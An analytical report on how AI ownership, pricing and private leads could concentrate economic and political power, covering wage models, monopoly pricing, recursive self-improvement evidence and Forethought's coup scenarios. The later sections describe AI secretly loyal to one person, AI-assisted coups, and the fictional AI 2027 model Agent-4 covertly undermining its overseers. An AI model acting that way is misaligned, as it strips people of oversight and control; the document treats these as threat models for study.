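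Autonomous AI can be a worker or a solver, while non-autonomous AI can only answer questions. The table gives the wages implied by the model if h is one half and knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in Ide and Talamàs's charts. The percentages are the share of problems the AI can solve.

| Person | No AI | AI that only assists (85%) | Autonomous AI (85%) | Autonomous AI (42.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
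| Can solve no problems alone | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Can solve 85% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| Can solve all of them | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The assistant more than doubles the lowest wage because it answers people's questions but can't take their jobs. Experts earn less because many workers no longer need them. Autonomous AI raises experts' earnings because they can supervise many cheap AI workers, but the lowest-paid people have to compete with those AI workers. If the AI is weak, the best experts also switch from helping human workers to supervising AI, so the lowest wage falls below its level without AI. Anyone with exactly the same knowledge as an autonomous AI loses, because firms can replace them with it.

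Total output is higher with autonomous AI, but part of it goes to the owners of compute. In the 85% case, each AI agent earns a rent of 0.85. If there are ten agents for every person, the owners of compute receive 8.5 units per person, while the best-paid human gets 2. Equal access to the model does little to spread this income unless chip ownership is also widespread.

Several changes to the assumptions would reverse these results. If the AI can solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people lose as well. They may also lose if asking for help takes so much time that each expert can support only a small team. If there is more compute than work worth doing, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. The same autonomous AI may also do the work of an ordinary employee in a rich country but that of an expert in a poorer one, where it would be more likely to help the least knowledgeable.

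Most jobs lie between the two cases. Ide and Talamàs point out that studies that find the largest gains among weaker workers tested AI assistants, so those results may not carry over to AI that does the work itself.

### AI that absorbs local knowledge

AI can also change who makes decisions and who owns things. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could never run an economy well, because people on the spot hold much of the necessary knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that transformative AI weakens this objection to central planning, both in economies and within companies.

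The model has a headquarters and two local managers, for example a café chain and the people who run two of its cafés. No contract can specify all the effort a good manager makes, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, so ownership affects how hard people try. If the chain owns the ovens, a manager who leaves has nothing. A manager who owns the ovens could keep some income if the deal with the chain ended, and so has more reason to learn the local tastes.

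Suppose first that only the manager can hold the local knowledge, and that the ovens are useless without it. Owning the ovens then gives the manager an extra reason to invest, but would give headquarters none. The total surplus is larger if the manager owns them, which is Hayek's conclusion.

Now suppose that AI can extract this knowledge from sales records and staff conversations. Headquarters can hold it together with the ovens and can coordinate the two cafés. Central ownership is certain to produce a larger surplus if:

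λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α is the fraction of that effort's value that the manager could achieve without headquarters. Coordination must make effort more than 2.5 times as valuable if α is 0.5, but only 1.3 times as valuable if α is 0.1.

Headquarters also has to be able to process what it learns. With N cafés, of which it can handle only K, the condition becomes:

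λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and α is 0.1. If headquarters can handle ten cafés, coordination must multiply the value of effort by about 11 to guarantee that centralisation wins. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, the multiplier only needs to be 1.1. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so centralisation may win even when they don't hold.

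A larger surplus doesn't mean everyone gains. Managers who don't own their cafés have less bargaining power and less reason to acquire skills. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that large firms can turn economic power into political power, for instance by lobbying.

Firms were centralising in this way before modern AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers increased their market share from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Computers probably contributed, but so did other things, and this trend is weak evidence about AI that can do nearly all cognitive work.

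Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can also move the other way. In many franchises, the manual already sets out most local decisions, while the hard-to-copy knowledge of marketing and supply chains is at headquarters. A restaurant owner with transformative AI could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but think the centre still has the advantage when local decisions strongly affect each other.

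Goldfarb says that decentralisation depends on widespread access to AI. If only a café chain has the AI, it can absorb an independent café owner's knowledge and give nothing back. If both can rent it, each can learn to do part of the other's job. The chain still has sales data from a hundred cafés, while the owner has data from one, so broad API access removes only part of the chain's advantage. Laws that let small firms take their data elsewhere could remove more of it. Other factors also favour local control, including rare situations that AI handles badly and decisions that people want a human to make.

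The model could also apply to an AI provider and its customers. A provider that learned a trade from its customers' requests could start to compete with them. Some contracts, including Anthropic's, forbid training on customers' data, which blocks the most direct way to learn from those requests.

### Contests in which gains cancel out

Economists call a task positional when how well someone does depends on how well others do. If AI helps everyone write better job applications, the number of jobs stays the same. Lawsuits and much advertising are similar.

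Suppose a landlord and a tenant have equally strong cases in a dispute, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to the quality of its legal work. Without AI, each has a 50% chance. If only the landlord has an AI that triples the quality of legal work, the tenant's chance falls to 25%. Renting the same AI brings it back to 50%, so access is very valuable to the tenant even though it only restores the original odds. If each side pays $1,000 for the AI, the provider earns $2,000 and neither side is more likely to win than before.

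The gains rarely cancel out. Better legal arguments may help the judge reach the right decision, and better applications may help employers find suitable people. AI may also make legal help cheap enough for people who would otherwise have given up. But the overall effect could also be negative. If AI lets each job seeker apply for five times as many jobs, employers have to sort through five times as many applications, and a well-written letter no longer shows that the applicant made an effort.

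Once everyone has AI, small differences in quality or quantity matter more. Suppose each side in a lawsuit has the same AI write many versions of an argument and submits the best one. One side can afford 1,000 drafts and the other 10. If every draft is equally likely to be the best, the richer side has the best one 1,000 times out of 1,010, or 99% of the time. The difference in quality may be small. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of 10 drafts averages about 91 and the best of 1,000 about 99.9. Someone writing a letter to a friend would hardly notice the improvement, but in a contest it could decide the result. This assumes each side can recognise its best draft and the judge always prefers the better argument. Judges are less consistent, and the facts of the case also count, so the real advantage would be smaller.

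Having a better AI has a similar effect to having more compute. In Ide and Talamàs' model, firms use a weaker AI only if it is much cheaper to run than the better one. Settling for the cheaper AI is harder in a contest, because an advertisement that is good enough today may fail once a rival has a better one. An owner that keeps its best AI private could therefore have a large advantage in court or in an election campaign, even if the AI it rents to everyone else is only slightly worse.

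Those who set the rules can limit this advantage without changing who has access to AI. If a court accepts only 20 pages from each side, the richer party can still pay for more drafts, but it can't overwhelm the other with paperwork.

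## Economic models: growth, prices and market shares

People who rent an AI may gain very little from it if its owner charges nearly as much as it is worth to them. The price also affects how many people use the AI, how much they invest in using it well, and how much revenue its owner can spend on growth or influence.

### Why a high price slows invention

*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; published in the Journal of Econometrics in 1995) sets out the standard economic model of general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity. One sector improves the technology itself, and many other industries invent ways to use it. Each side's inventions make the other's more valuable. For example, a better electric motor makes it worth redesigning factories, which in turn makes further improvements to the motor more valuable.

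The model has two spillovers, meaning benefits that go to someone who didn't pay for them. One is between the owner of the technology and its users. Suppose a hospital could save $10 million by spending $6 million to reorganise its records so that a rented AI can work with them. If the AI's owner can raise its price enough to take half of the saving, the hospital would keep only $5 million, so it won't make the investment. Similarly, the owner could spend $6 million making the AI better at reading scans, which would be worth $10 million to hospitals, but it would lose money if it could collect only half of that.

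The other spillover occurs among the industries that use the technology. A hospital that reorganises its records becomes a bigger customer for the AI, which gives the AI's owner more reason to improve it. Law firms and farms then get a better AI too, but the hospital has no reason to count their benefit when deciding whether to invest.

A high price therefore leads users to invest less in their own inventions. They then have less use for a better AI, so the owner has less reason to build one. But a price that only covers the cost of running the AI gives the owner no return on improving it, so no single price gives both sides the right incentive. Keeping the AI private discourages invention in other industries more than any high price would, because they then can't build on the AI at all.

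### How sellers and users divide the gains

Suppose buyers want q = 100 − p units of AI at a price of p, and each unit costs 20 to supply. The buyer who values AI most would pay almost 100 for a unit, the next slightly less, and so on.

If many sellers compete, they push the price down to 20 and supply 80 units. Users gain the difference between what the AI is worth to them and what they pay, which comes to ½ × 80 × 80 = 3,200. A single seller charging p earns (p − 20) × (100 − p), so it earns the most, 1,600, by charging 60 and selling 40 units. Users then gain only 800. The remaining 800 of the original 3,200 is lost because 40 units worth more than they cost to supply go unsold.

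| Sellers | Price | Units sold | Users' gain | Sellers' profit | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 20 | 80 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Five | 33 | 67 | 2,222 | 889 | 89 |
| Two | 47 | 53 | 1,422 | 1,422 | 356 |
| One | 60 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 | 800 |
| One that charges each buyer the most it would pay | 20 to 100 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |

The rows for two and five sellers assume that each seller decides separately how much capacity to offer. Even a second seller makes a large difference to users.

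The monopolist ends up with twice as much as all its customers combined, and it can spend the money as a single actor. Suppose each unit goes to a different buyer and the government is considering a rule that would protect the monopoly. The rule is worth 1,600 to the monopolist. It costs the 80 people who would have bought at the competitive price 2,400 in total, but only 30 each on average. The monopolist therefore has good reason to hire lobbyists, while few buyers would find it worth their time to write a letter opposing the rule.

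In the last row, as many people use the AI as under full competition, but the owner gets the entire gain. This would require the owner to know exactly what each customer would pay, which no real seller does. But a provider that negotiates separately with each large customer can partly approximate this outcome, especially if it can see how much each one relies on the service.

The example leaves out the cost of developing the AI. If each seller had to spend 500 on training a model, a market with three sellers would not last, since each would earn only 400 from sales. Two sellers would earn 711 each, enough to stay in business. High training costs can therefore limit the number of sellers even if nobody breaks competition law, and at a price of 20 no seller could recover its training costs. The example also treats users as the final beneficiaries, but if they are firms that compete with each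 other, they may have to pass most of their gain on to their own customers. Finally, the example covers a single period, so the owner cannot reinvest profit in a better model or a larger business.

### How a lead could compound

Suppose an actor with 1% of the world's output uses a private AI to grow by 50% a year, while everyone else grows by 5%. Its output relative to everyone else's after t years is:

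(1 ÷ 99) × (1.5 ÷ 1.05)^t

| Years | Actor's share of world output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 13 | 51% |
| 19 | 90% |

The actor remains a small part of the economy for the first five years, but it accounts for half of all output after about 13 years.

If everyone else could rent an AI good enough to let them grow by 40% a year, the actor would need about 67 years to reach a 50% share. The length of the lead matters just as much, because the actor's share stops at about 3% if competitors match its growth after three years. Anyone assessing whether a private AI threatens the balance of power therefore has to estimate how long its owner can stay ahead.

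### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a version of this argument in which the leader doesn't need a better growth formula than anyone else. Forethought, a research organisation, starts from AI that has automated both mental and physical work. Economic output can then buy more labour, in the form of chips and robots, which produces more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. A simple equation for this is:

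Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, and k sets how strongly size affects growth. Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, so they initially grow at 2% and 1% a year. After 25 years their outputs are 4 and 1.33, and the larger economy is three times the size of the smaller. After 45 years they are 20 and 1.8, a ratio of 11 to 1. The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so it can only describe growth before physical limits set in. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

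Trade weakens the argument considerably. Countries that trade freely grow as a bloc, and a bloc of all other countries would outgrow the United States, which has about a quarter of world output. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks reaching that share is possible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

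No country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips requires machines and materials from many countries, and a leading country that suddenly stopped trading would have to reinvent much of that supply chain. Forethought suggests that the leading country might accept a temporary loss of output for lasting dominance, threaten to stop trading to negotiate better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually.

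The objection Forethought finds more convincing is that followers can copy the leader's technology. The leader has to discover each technology, while others can buy a robot and take it apart, hire away engineers or steal files. Selling AI through an API makes copying easier, because foreign developers can train their own models on its outputs. To prevent copying, a government would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks this would most likely happen through an alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try.

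Wide rental is therefore one of the main obstacles to outgrowth. A government that wants its country to dominate thus has a reason to restrict rental abroad, even if doing so lowers income at home.

Energy and raw materials also limit growth. The actor that grows by 50% a year multiplies its output almost 200 times in 13 years. Even if it cut its energy use per unit of output by 90%, it would need about 20 times as much energy as it did at the start. If it began with 1% of the world's energy use, that would be a fifth of today's total. Other people own most of the mines, land and power stations it would have to use, and they could charge more as its demand grew. Forethought points to space as a way around this limit, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that was temporarily far ahead could claim most of the solar system's energy, which would make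 its lead permanent.

Other countries might act before the leader outgrows the rest of the world. Forethought sets military intervention aside, although its conclusion depends heavily on whether it happens. Rivals could stop selling the leader chipmaking equipment, or attack its data centres and power supply. They would find such an attack hard to justify, because the leader can outgrow the world without aggression. But they would have years of warning from trade and production figures.

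A single company would have a harder time outgrowing the rest of the world. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. Forethought originally estimated that capital would double once a year just after AI can do all human work. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, and it would have to keep its monopoly and avoid government intervention throughout. Forethought later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because the AI would have improved greatly by then, but it still considers the scenario unlikely.

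### AI research as a shortcut

A lead in AI research could grow much faster than a lead in manufacturing. Building a factory takes months or years, but a developer that finds a better training method can use it straight away on the chips it already has. If the new model is also better at AI research, the next improvement may come sooner. AI developers call this process recursive self-improvement.

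METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published some of the best evidence on how close this is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR's original results showed that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Choosing a research direction needs the same kind of judgement, and it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

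METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) directly examined whether AI was speeding up research, rather than whether it could complete research tasks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

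A developer's lead over its rivals would vary widely across this range. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of rivals who continue at the old pace. After a year at 1.1 times that pace, it is about seven months ahead. At twice the pace it is 18 months ahead, and at 2.9 times almost 29. But if the rivals also double their pace, they can cover the original six-month gap in three months. AI therefore lengthens leads if it speeds up only its owner's research, but shortens them if it speeds up everyone's. Anthropic's filters on the rented version of Fable 5 cover work on building cutting-edge AI, so rival developers can't count on getting the same help from the model as Anthropic's own staff.

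Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, explaining that the confidential information "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, knowing how a company uses AI in its research is valuable to competitors even without access to the AI. The redactions also make METR's estimate harder to check. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, takes the acceleration more seriously. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it will compound is far from certain, since research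 that goes twice as fast now need not go four times as fast a year later.

Google's accounts are harder to interpret. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) said that AI was automating some parts of AI research but not significantly accelerating it end to end. A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

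Both statements could be true. If coding takes up a fifth of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 82% as long as before. Research may also get harder as the easy ideas run out, so that a laboratory needs more and more help from AI to keep up its usual pace. The statements also had different purposes, since one was part of a risk assessment, in which rapid self-improvement would be a warning sign, and the other came from an interview about why the company was doing well. Neither includes a measurement of how much longer Google's progress would have taken without AI.

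Even a real lead in research might not become a lasting economic lead. Kavukcuoglu seems to think Google's strength comes partly from things other than research. In the same interview, he said that making its own chips, building data centres and putting models into its own products helped Google stay competitive (羅, 2026, *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*).

### Competition among models, concentration around them

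Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, predicted in 2024 that assets like these would decide who dominates AI. They ask two questions about any innovation. Can the innovator stop others from copying it? And do competitors need other assets that existing firms control? They expected secrecy and patents to fail as lasting barriers, because rivals would soon learn to build similar models. But they thought large firms would keep control of six complementary assets:

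- computing facilities
- the ability to run models for many users
- safety and governance procedures
- the benchmarks that people use to compare models
- large amounts of non-public training data
- data from users, which helps improve the model and attract more users

New firms would then mostly build applications on top of other companies' models, much as app developers depend on Apple and Google. Azoulay and colleagues thought the market might become more open if a "rogue" technology giant gave its models away to weaken its rivals or help its other businesses. They had Meta in mind, but doubted that it would stay open under competitive pressure.

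More recent data support only part of this prediction. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD brief, reports that the number of developers offering the best available model at a given price rose from two to eight in three years. These developers included both large technology companies and newer specialists, and most held that position for only a few months. The number of firms developing language models increased from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80%.

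By contrast, the chip and cloud layers beneath AI models are concentrated. Nvidia had 90% of the market for the main type of AI chip in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on data centres and other capital in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. The OECD warns that firms active in several layers can favour their own products, combine AI with services that customers already use, and make it expensive for customers to leave. It cites Korinek and Vipra (2025), among others, on the risk that such concentration strengthens first movers' advantages.

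Competition among eight developers benefits customers who rent access to models, but the OECD's price data cover only those rentable models. A developer could face strong competition for its public models and still have no rival to the one it uses internally. The brief does list selective access to the most capable models as a risk, because it could help large companies in software, cybersecurity and finance shut out smaller ones.

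### When wide access benefits users

Competition among AI developers doesn't help users much if one of the developers' suppliers has a monopoly. In the earlier market, where buyers want 100 − p units, suppose the whole cost of 20 per unit is the cost of making and running chips. Many developers compete to sell AI, but one company owns all the chips. It charges developers 60 per unit, and they pass the price on to users. Users gain 800 and the chip owner earns 1,600, as if there were a single AI company.

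If there is only one chip owner and only one developer, users do even worse. The chip owner again charges 60, and the developer adds its own margin and charges 80. Only 20 units are sold. Users gain 200, the developer earns 400 and the chip owner earns 800, while 1,800 of the possible gain is lost. In this case, merging the two monopolies would lower the price to 60 but give one company more power.

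Whoever controls something scarce that other companies need can take much of the gain. If five equally good models compete to be the default assistant on a popular phone, each developer may offer the phone maker most of the profit it expects from the position. If only one publisher has the records needed to train a good legal model, competing developers will bid up the price of those records. Spare chips, several independent sources of data and easy switching between services weaken this bargaining power, as do open-weight models if enough companies have the chips to host them.

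AI users can own the scarce asset. In one of Forethought's examples, American AI instructs workers in German factories how to build advanced robots. If a single company sells the AI, it can charge a monopoly price and take most of the gain. If several companies compete to sell it, the German firms may keep most of the gain, because factories are then scarcer than AI. The finished robots are also in Germany. Countries with neither strong AI companies nor assets that AI companies need are in a weaker position. The OECD expects them to benefit from higher productivity but to receive little of the profit from AI development, and to be more exposed to price rises, export controls and interruptions in service.

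## Scenario studies: why owners might keep the best AI, and what they could do with it

Competition between AI companies helps customers only if the companies keep selling access to their AI. A developer whose AI can trade shares, design drugs and write software might earn more by doing these things itself than by renting the AI to banks, drug companies and software firms. The developer might also want to keep the AI away from its rivals.

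Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected AI companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models that can do AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as company culture. The sample was small and self-selected, since 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.

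### Reasons to keep the best AI

Some advantages are worth more the fewer people have them. Suppose an AI can tell that a share priced at $100 will soon be worth $110. If only one fund knows this, it can buy slowly and make close to $10 a share. If ten funds rent the same AI, their rush to buy pushes the price to nearly $110, and they make almost nothing. The developer can't recover the lost profit through fees, because the funds won't pay more for the AI than they can earn with it. It would make more by keeping the AI private and trading on the prediction. Many other uses of AI don't lose value when they are shared. A clinic that reads scans with a rented AI loses nothing when a clinic in another city does the same, so the developer can charge both.

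Selling access also helps competitors. Twelve of the interviewees thought companies would hold models back to protect their lead, and six mentioned the risk that others would copy or misuse the models. Ten pointed to scarce compute, since a chip serving customers can't run experiments. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of AI researchers' salaries. If so, customers would have to pay more than $1 million for that compute before selling became the better use of it. This argument depends on a shortage of chips, because a developer that could buy as many as it wanted would both serve customers and run experiments.

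The owner of a model can also enter its customers' markets. Cursor, a popular coding app, runs largely on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic sells a competing product called Claude Code. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools and together held more than 70% of it. Brookings expects more such conflicts, because rival models are becoming interchangeable and model developers need the profits from applications to pay for their data centres. A developer could keep its newest model for its own app and offer competitors an older one. For now, an app maker that loses access can switch to another company's model or to a cheap Chinese open-weight one.

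Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* relates the choice between selling a model and keeping it to the size of the developer's lead. A developer that is far ahead can sell its models at a large markup. Evenly matched developers can't, so they should sell products built on their models. A developer with a narrow lead may do best to keep its newest model to itself and use it to build products that nobody else can match. The newsletter placed OpenAI and Anthropic in the narrow-lead group.

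### Reasons to sell it

A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that AI laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue. A company that kept its best model to itself would give up income just when it had to pay for the next one. Google, which has other profitable businesses, can bear this loss more easily than a company that depends on API sales.

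AI companies also know little about most other industries. A drug company that already runs clinical trials and sells to doctors may be willing to pay more for the AI than the developer could earn by discovering drugs itself. This reason to sell would weaken if AI could do most of the drug company's work too.

Seven interviewees thought the government might not let a company keep such a system to itself. One predicted that the FBI would raid it.

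In a 2026 interview quoted by Big Technology, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea of withholding the best models: "I want to put that in everyone's hands." In October he told POLITICO that it would be completely unacceptable for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out the benefits, according to Huxiu's Chinese digest of the interview, *Sam Altman专访* (2026). *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) reports his view that society should tolerate some scams and hacks in return for the technology's benefits.

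These statements offer some assurance, because breaking such a public promise would embarrass a company. But they don't rule out a long head start, since OpenAI can intend to sell every model it builds and still always have a better one than its customers. In the POLITICO interview, Altman also said that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best. A month earlier, he had told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon".

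### Could every developer refuse to sell?

Suppose several developers have equally good AI and none of them sells it. Each would have to spend $10 million on things like customer support and misuse monitoring before it could start. A sole seller would then earn $100 million after running costs. If two or more sell, competition pushes the price down to the cost of running the AI, and each seller loses its $10 million. With two developers, A and B, the profits in millions of dollars are:

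| | B keeps its AI | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its AI** | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 90 |
| **A sells** | A 90, B 0 | A −10, B −10 |

"Nobody sells" is not stable in a single round, because either developer could gain $90 million by selling. The stable outcomes have exactly one seller, since a second would lose money. If the developers have to decide at the same time, each may sell with some probability. Let q be the chance that a developer keeps its AI, and n the number of developers. Selling and keeping are equally profitable on average when:

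100 × q^(n − 1) = 10

With two developers, each has a 10% chance (q) of not selling, so the chance that neither sells is 1%. With five, q is about 56%, and the chance that nobody sells is about 6%.

Even if the game repeats every year, the threat of a price war is too weak with these payoffs to stop developers from selling. A developer that keeps its AI to itself earns nothing, and a price war can't leave it worse off than that for long, because it can stop selling. It would therefore take the $90 million and accept the price war.

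The threat works only if keeping the AI is profitable. Suppose each developer makes v million dollars a year by using its AI privately, for instance to trade shares, and that these profits end for good the year after anyone starts selling. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, the lost profits are worth 0.9v + 0.81v + … = 9v. A developer gains by selling only if v is less than 10. Private profits of more than $10 million a year could therefore keep everyone out of the market, but only if the others would notice a sale and each accept a $10 million loss to punish the seller. An explicit agreement not to sell would probably break competition law.

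Real AI companies already have sales departments, so they have paid much of the cost of setting up to sell. Their models also differ enough that several can be sold at a profit. A general refusal to sell therefore looks unlikely.

### Selling one model and keeping another

A developer can also keep its best model and sell a weaker one. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies to train a large model, never release it, and use it to make cheaper ones for sale.

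Competition does little to stop developers from keeping their best AI to themselves. To win customers, a developer needs a model only slightly better than its rivals' public ones. If it is nine months ahead, it can sell a model that is one month ahead and keep eight months of progress to itself. If all developers hold back six months of progress, they can still compete on price while every customer is half a year behind the best models. Competition is therefore a good reason to expect cheap, capable public AI, but a weaker reason to expect the public to get the best AI.

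*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The delay has probably been shorter for more recent models, but outsiders often don't know exactly how long it is.

### Exclusive access and coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers the most extreme use of a private lead in AI, which is to stage a coup. The paper focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. Part of the danger comes from AI systems loyal to one person, openly or in secret. But even without such systems, a few people could become far more powerful if nobody else had AI this good.

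Forethought describes several ways that people who control the best AI could use it to seize power. In one scenario, a company's AI automates research and then manufacturing. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones. In another, only a president and a few senior officials can use the best hacking AI. The president uses it to take control of the army's robots and disbands the legislature. Both scenarios require robots on a scale that doesn't yet exist. In a slower scenario, a leader would only need much better advice than their opponents have. The leader could use AI to design propaganda, build alliances and find legal loopholes, and so remove the checks on their power one at a time.

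Forethought argues that if everyone had these capabilities, different actors could keep each other in check. An opposition party with the same AI could recognise a legal manoeuvre early and prepare a challenge. An army could find the weaknesses in its own robots before an attacker did. This is plausible when the defenders can act on what they learn, but less so when they have the AI and lack the compute, legal authority or time to use it.

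Forethought expects access to become concentrated in two ways. The first is that fewer projects will have the best AI. Rising costs could force developers out, automated research could extend the leader's advantage, and governments could merge the remaining projects. So far, though, the OECD's figures show that rising costs have not reduced the number of developers with leading public models.

Access could also become concentrated within an AI project. Many employees of AI companies can now use models that the public can't. But a company might restrict the most dangerous capabilities while its executives exempt themselves, or use AI to replace the researchers who need access. Executives could also assign more compute to their own work. So even if a company has a billion customers, only a handful of people might have access to its best AI.

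When Forethought published its study, no rule required developers to disclose what their internal models could do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points to newer rules in California, New York and the European Union that call for periodic reports. It proposes that developers disclose these models' capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance. Such disclosure would make a developer's lead harder to hide, provided that someone independent can check the reports.

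Forethought would make most capabilities public but share the dangerous ones more selectively:

| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Strategic advice | Usually the public. If that is too dangerous, then staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then a wider group |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
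| Weapons design | No wide access, with several government bodies overseeing its development and use |

The aim is to avoid both a single holder, who could stage a coup, and universal access, which would help terrorists. This works only if the holders are independent. If ten organisations all rent the AI from one company, that company can cut them all off on the same day.

### One project or several

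Some people want to merge all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) covers the arguments for and against this.

A single project would have no Western competitors to race against, so it would have less reason to neglect safety. Pooling compute might also increase the West's lead over China, which would give the project time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by pooling its own resources. Competition can also improve safety, since companies have a reason to expose each other's failures.

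Several projects may also be harder to secure. If a thief has a 10% chance of stealing the model from each of three equally advanced projects, the chance of at least one theft is 27%. A single project with the same defences would face a 10% risk, and government help might reduce it further. But a single project would also be a more valuable target, and Forethought expects it to face earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought also thinks the government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies. It is unsure which effect is larger, and lists security among the main ways its overall conclusion could be wrong.

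Forethought concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no rival to take its customers, and few outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. It would also work closely with the government, so the two would no longer be independent centres of power. Forethought says a single project would have no incentive to sell its most advanced systems to keep up with competitors. It would still want revenue, but it could sell a weaker model at a high price.

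Forethought suggests two rules that could limit any leader's advantage. One would require the leader to offer cheap API access to models close to its best. The other would require it to sell other AI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model (effective compute also counts improvements in training methods). The second rule gives more protection, because the leader can't switch off a model that its rivals hold. Both rules need someone able to enforce them, because a monopolist wouldn't lose business to competitors by refusing to sell and might start to ignore the rules once it was powerful enough.

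### A private lead in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. OpenBrain uses each new model for its own research first. Agent-1 speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by 50%, and OpenBrain releases it only after competitors have matched the previous model. By January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress.

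AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. A 50% speed-up in algorithmic progress therefore gives OpenBrain 15 months of ordinary AI progress in a year, and a tripling gives it 24 months. Its lead over rivals without the speed-up would grow by three months in the first case and by a year in the second. Releasing Agent-1 gives rivals some of the same speed-up, but by then OpenBrain is moving on to a better model.

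OpenBrain, the owner in *AI 2027*, doesn't keep its power for long. It becomes a corporation of AIs with fewer and fewer human managers, and a model called Agent-4 secretly undermines the managers' oversight. In one of the two endings, AI kills nearly everyone.

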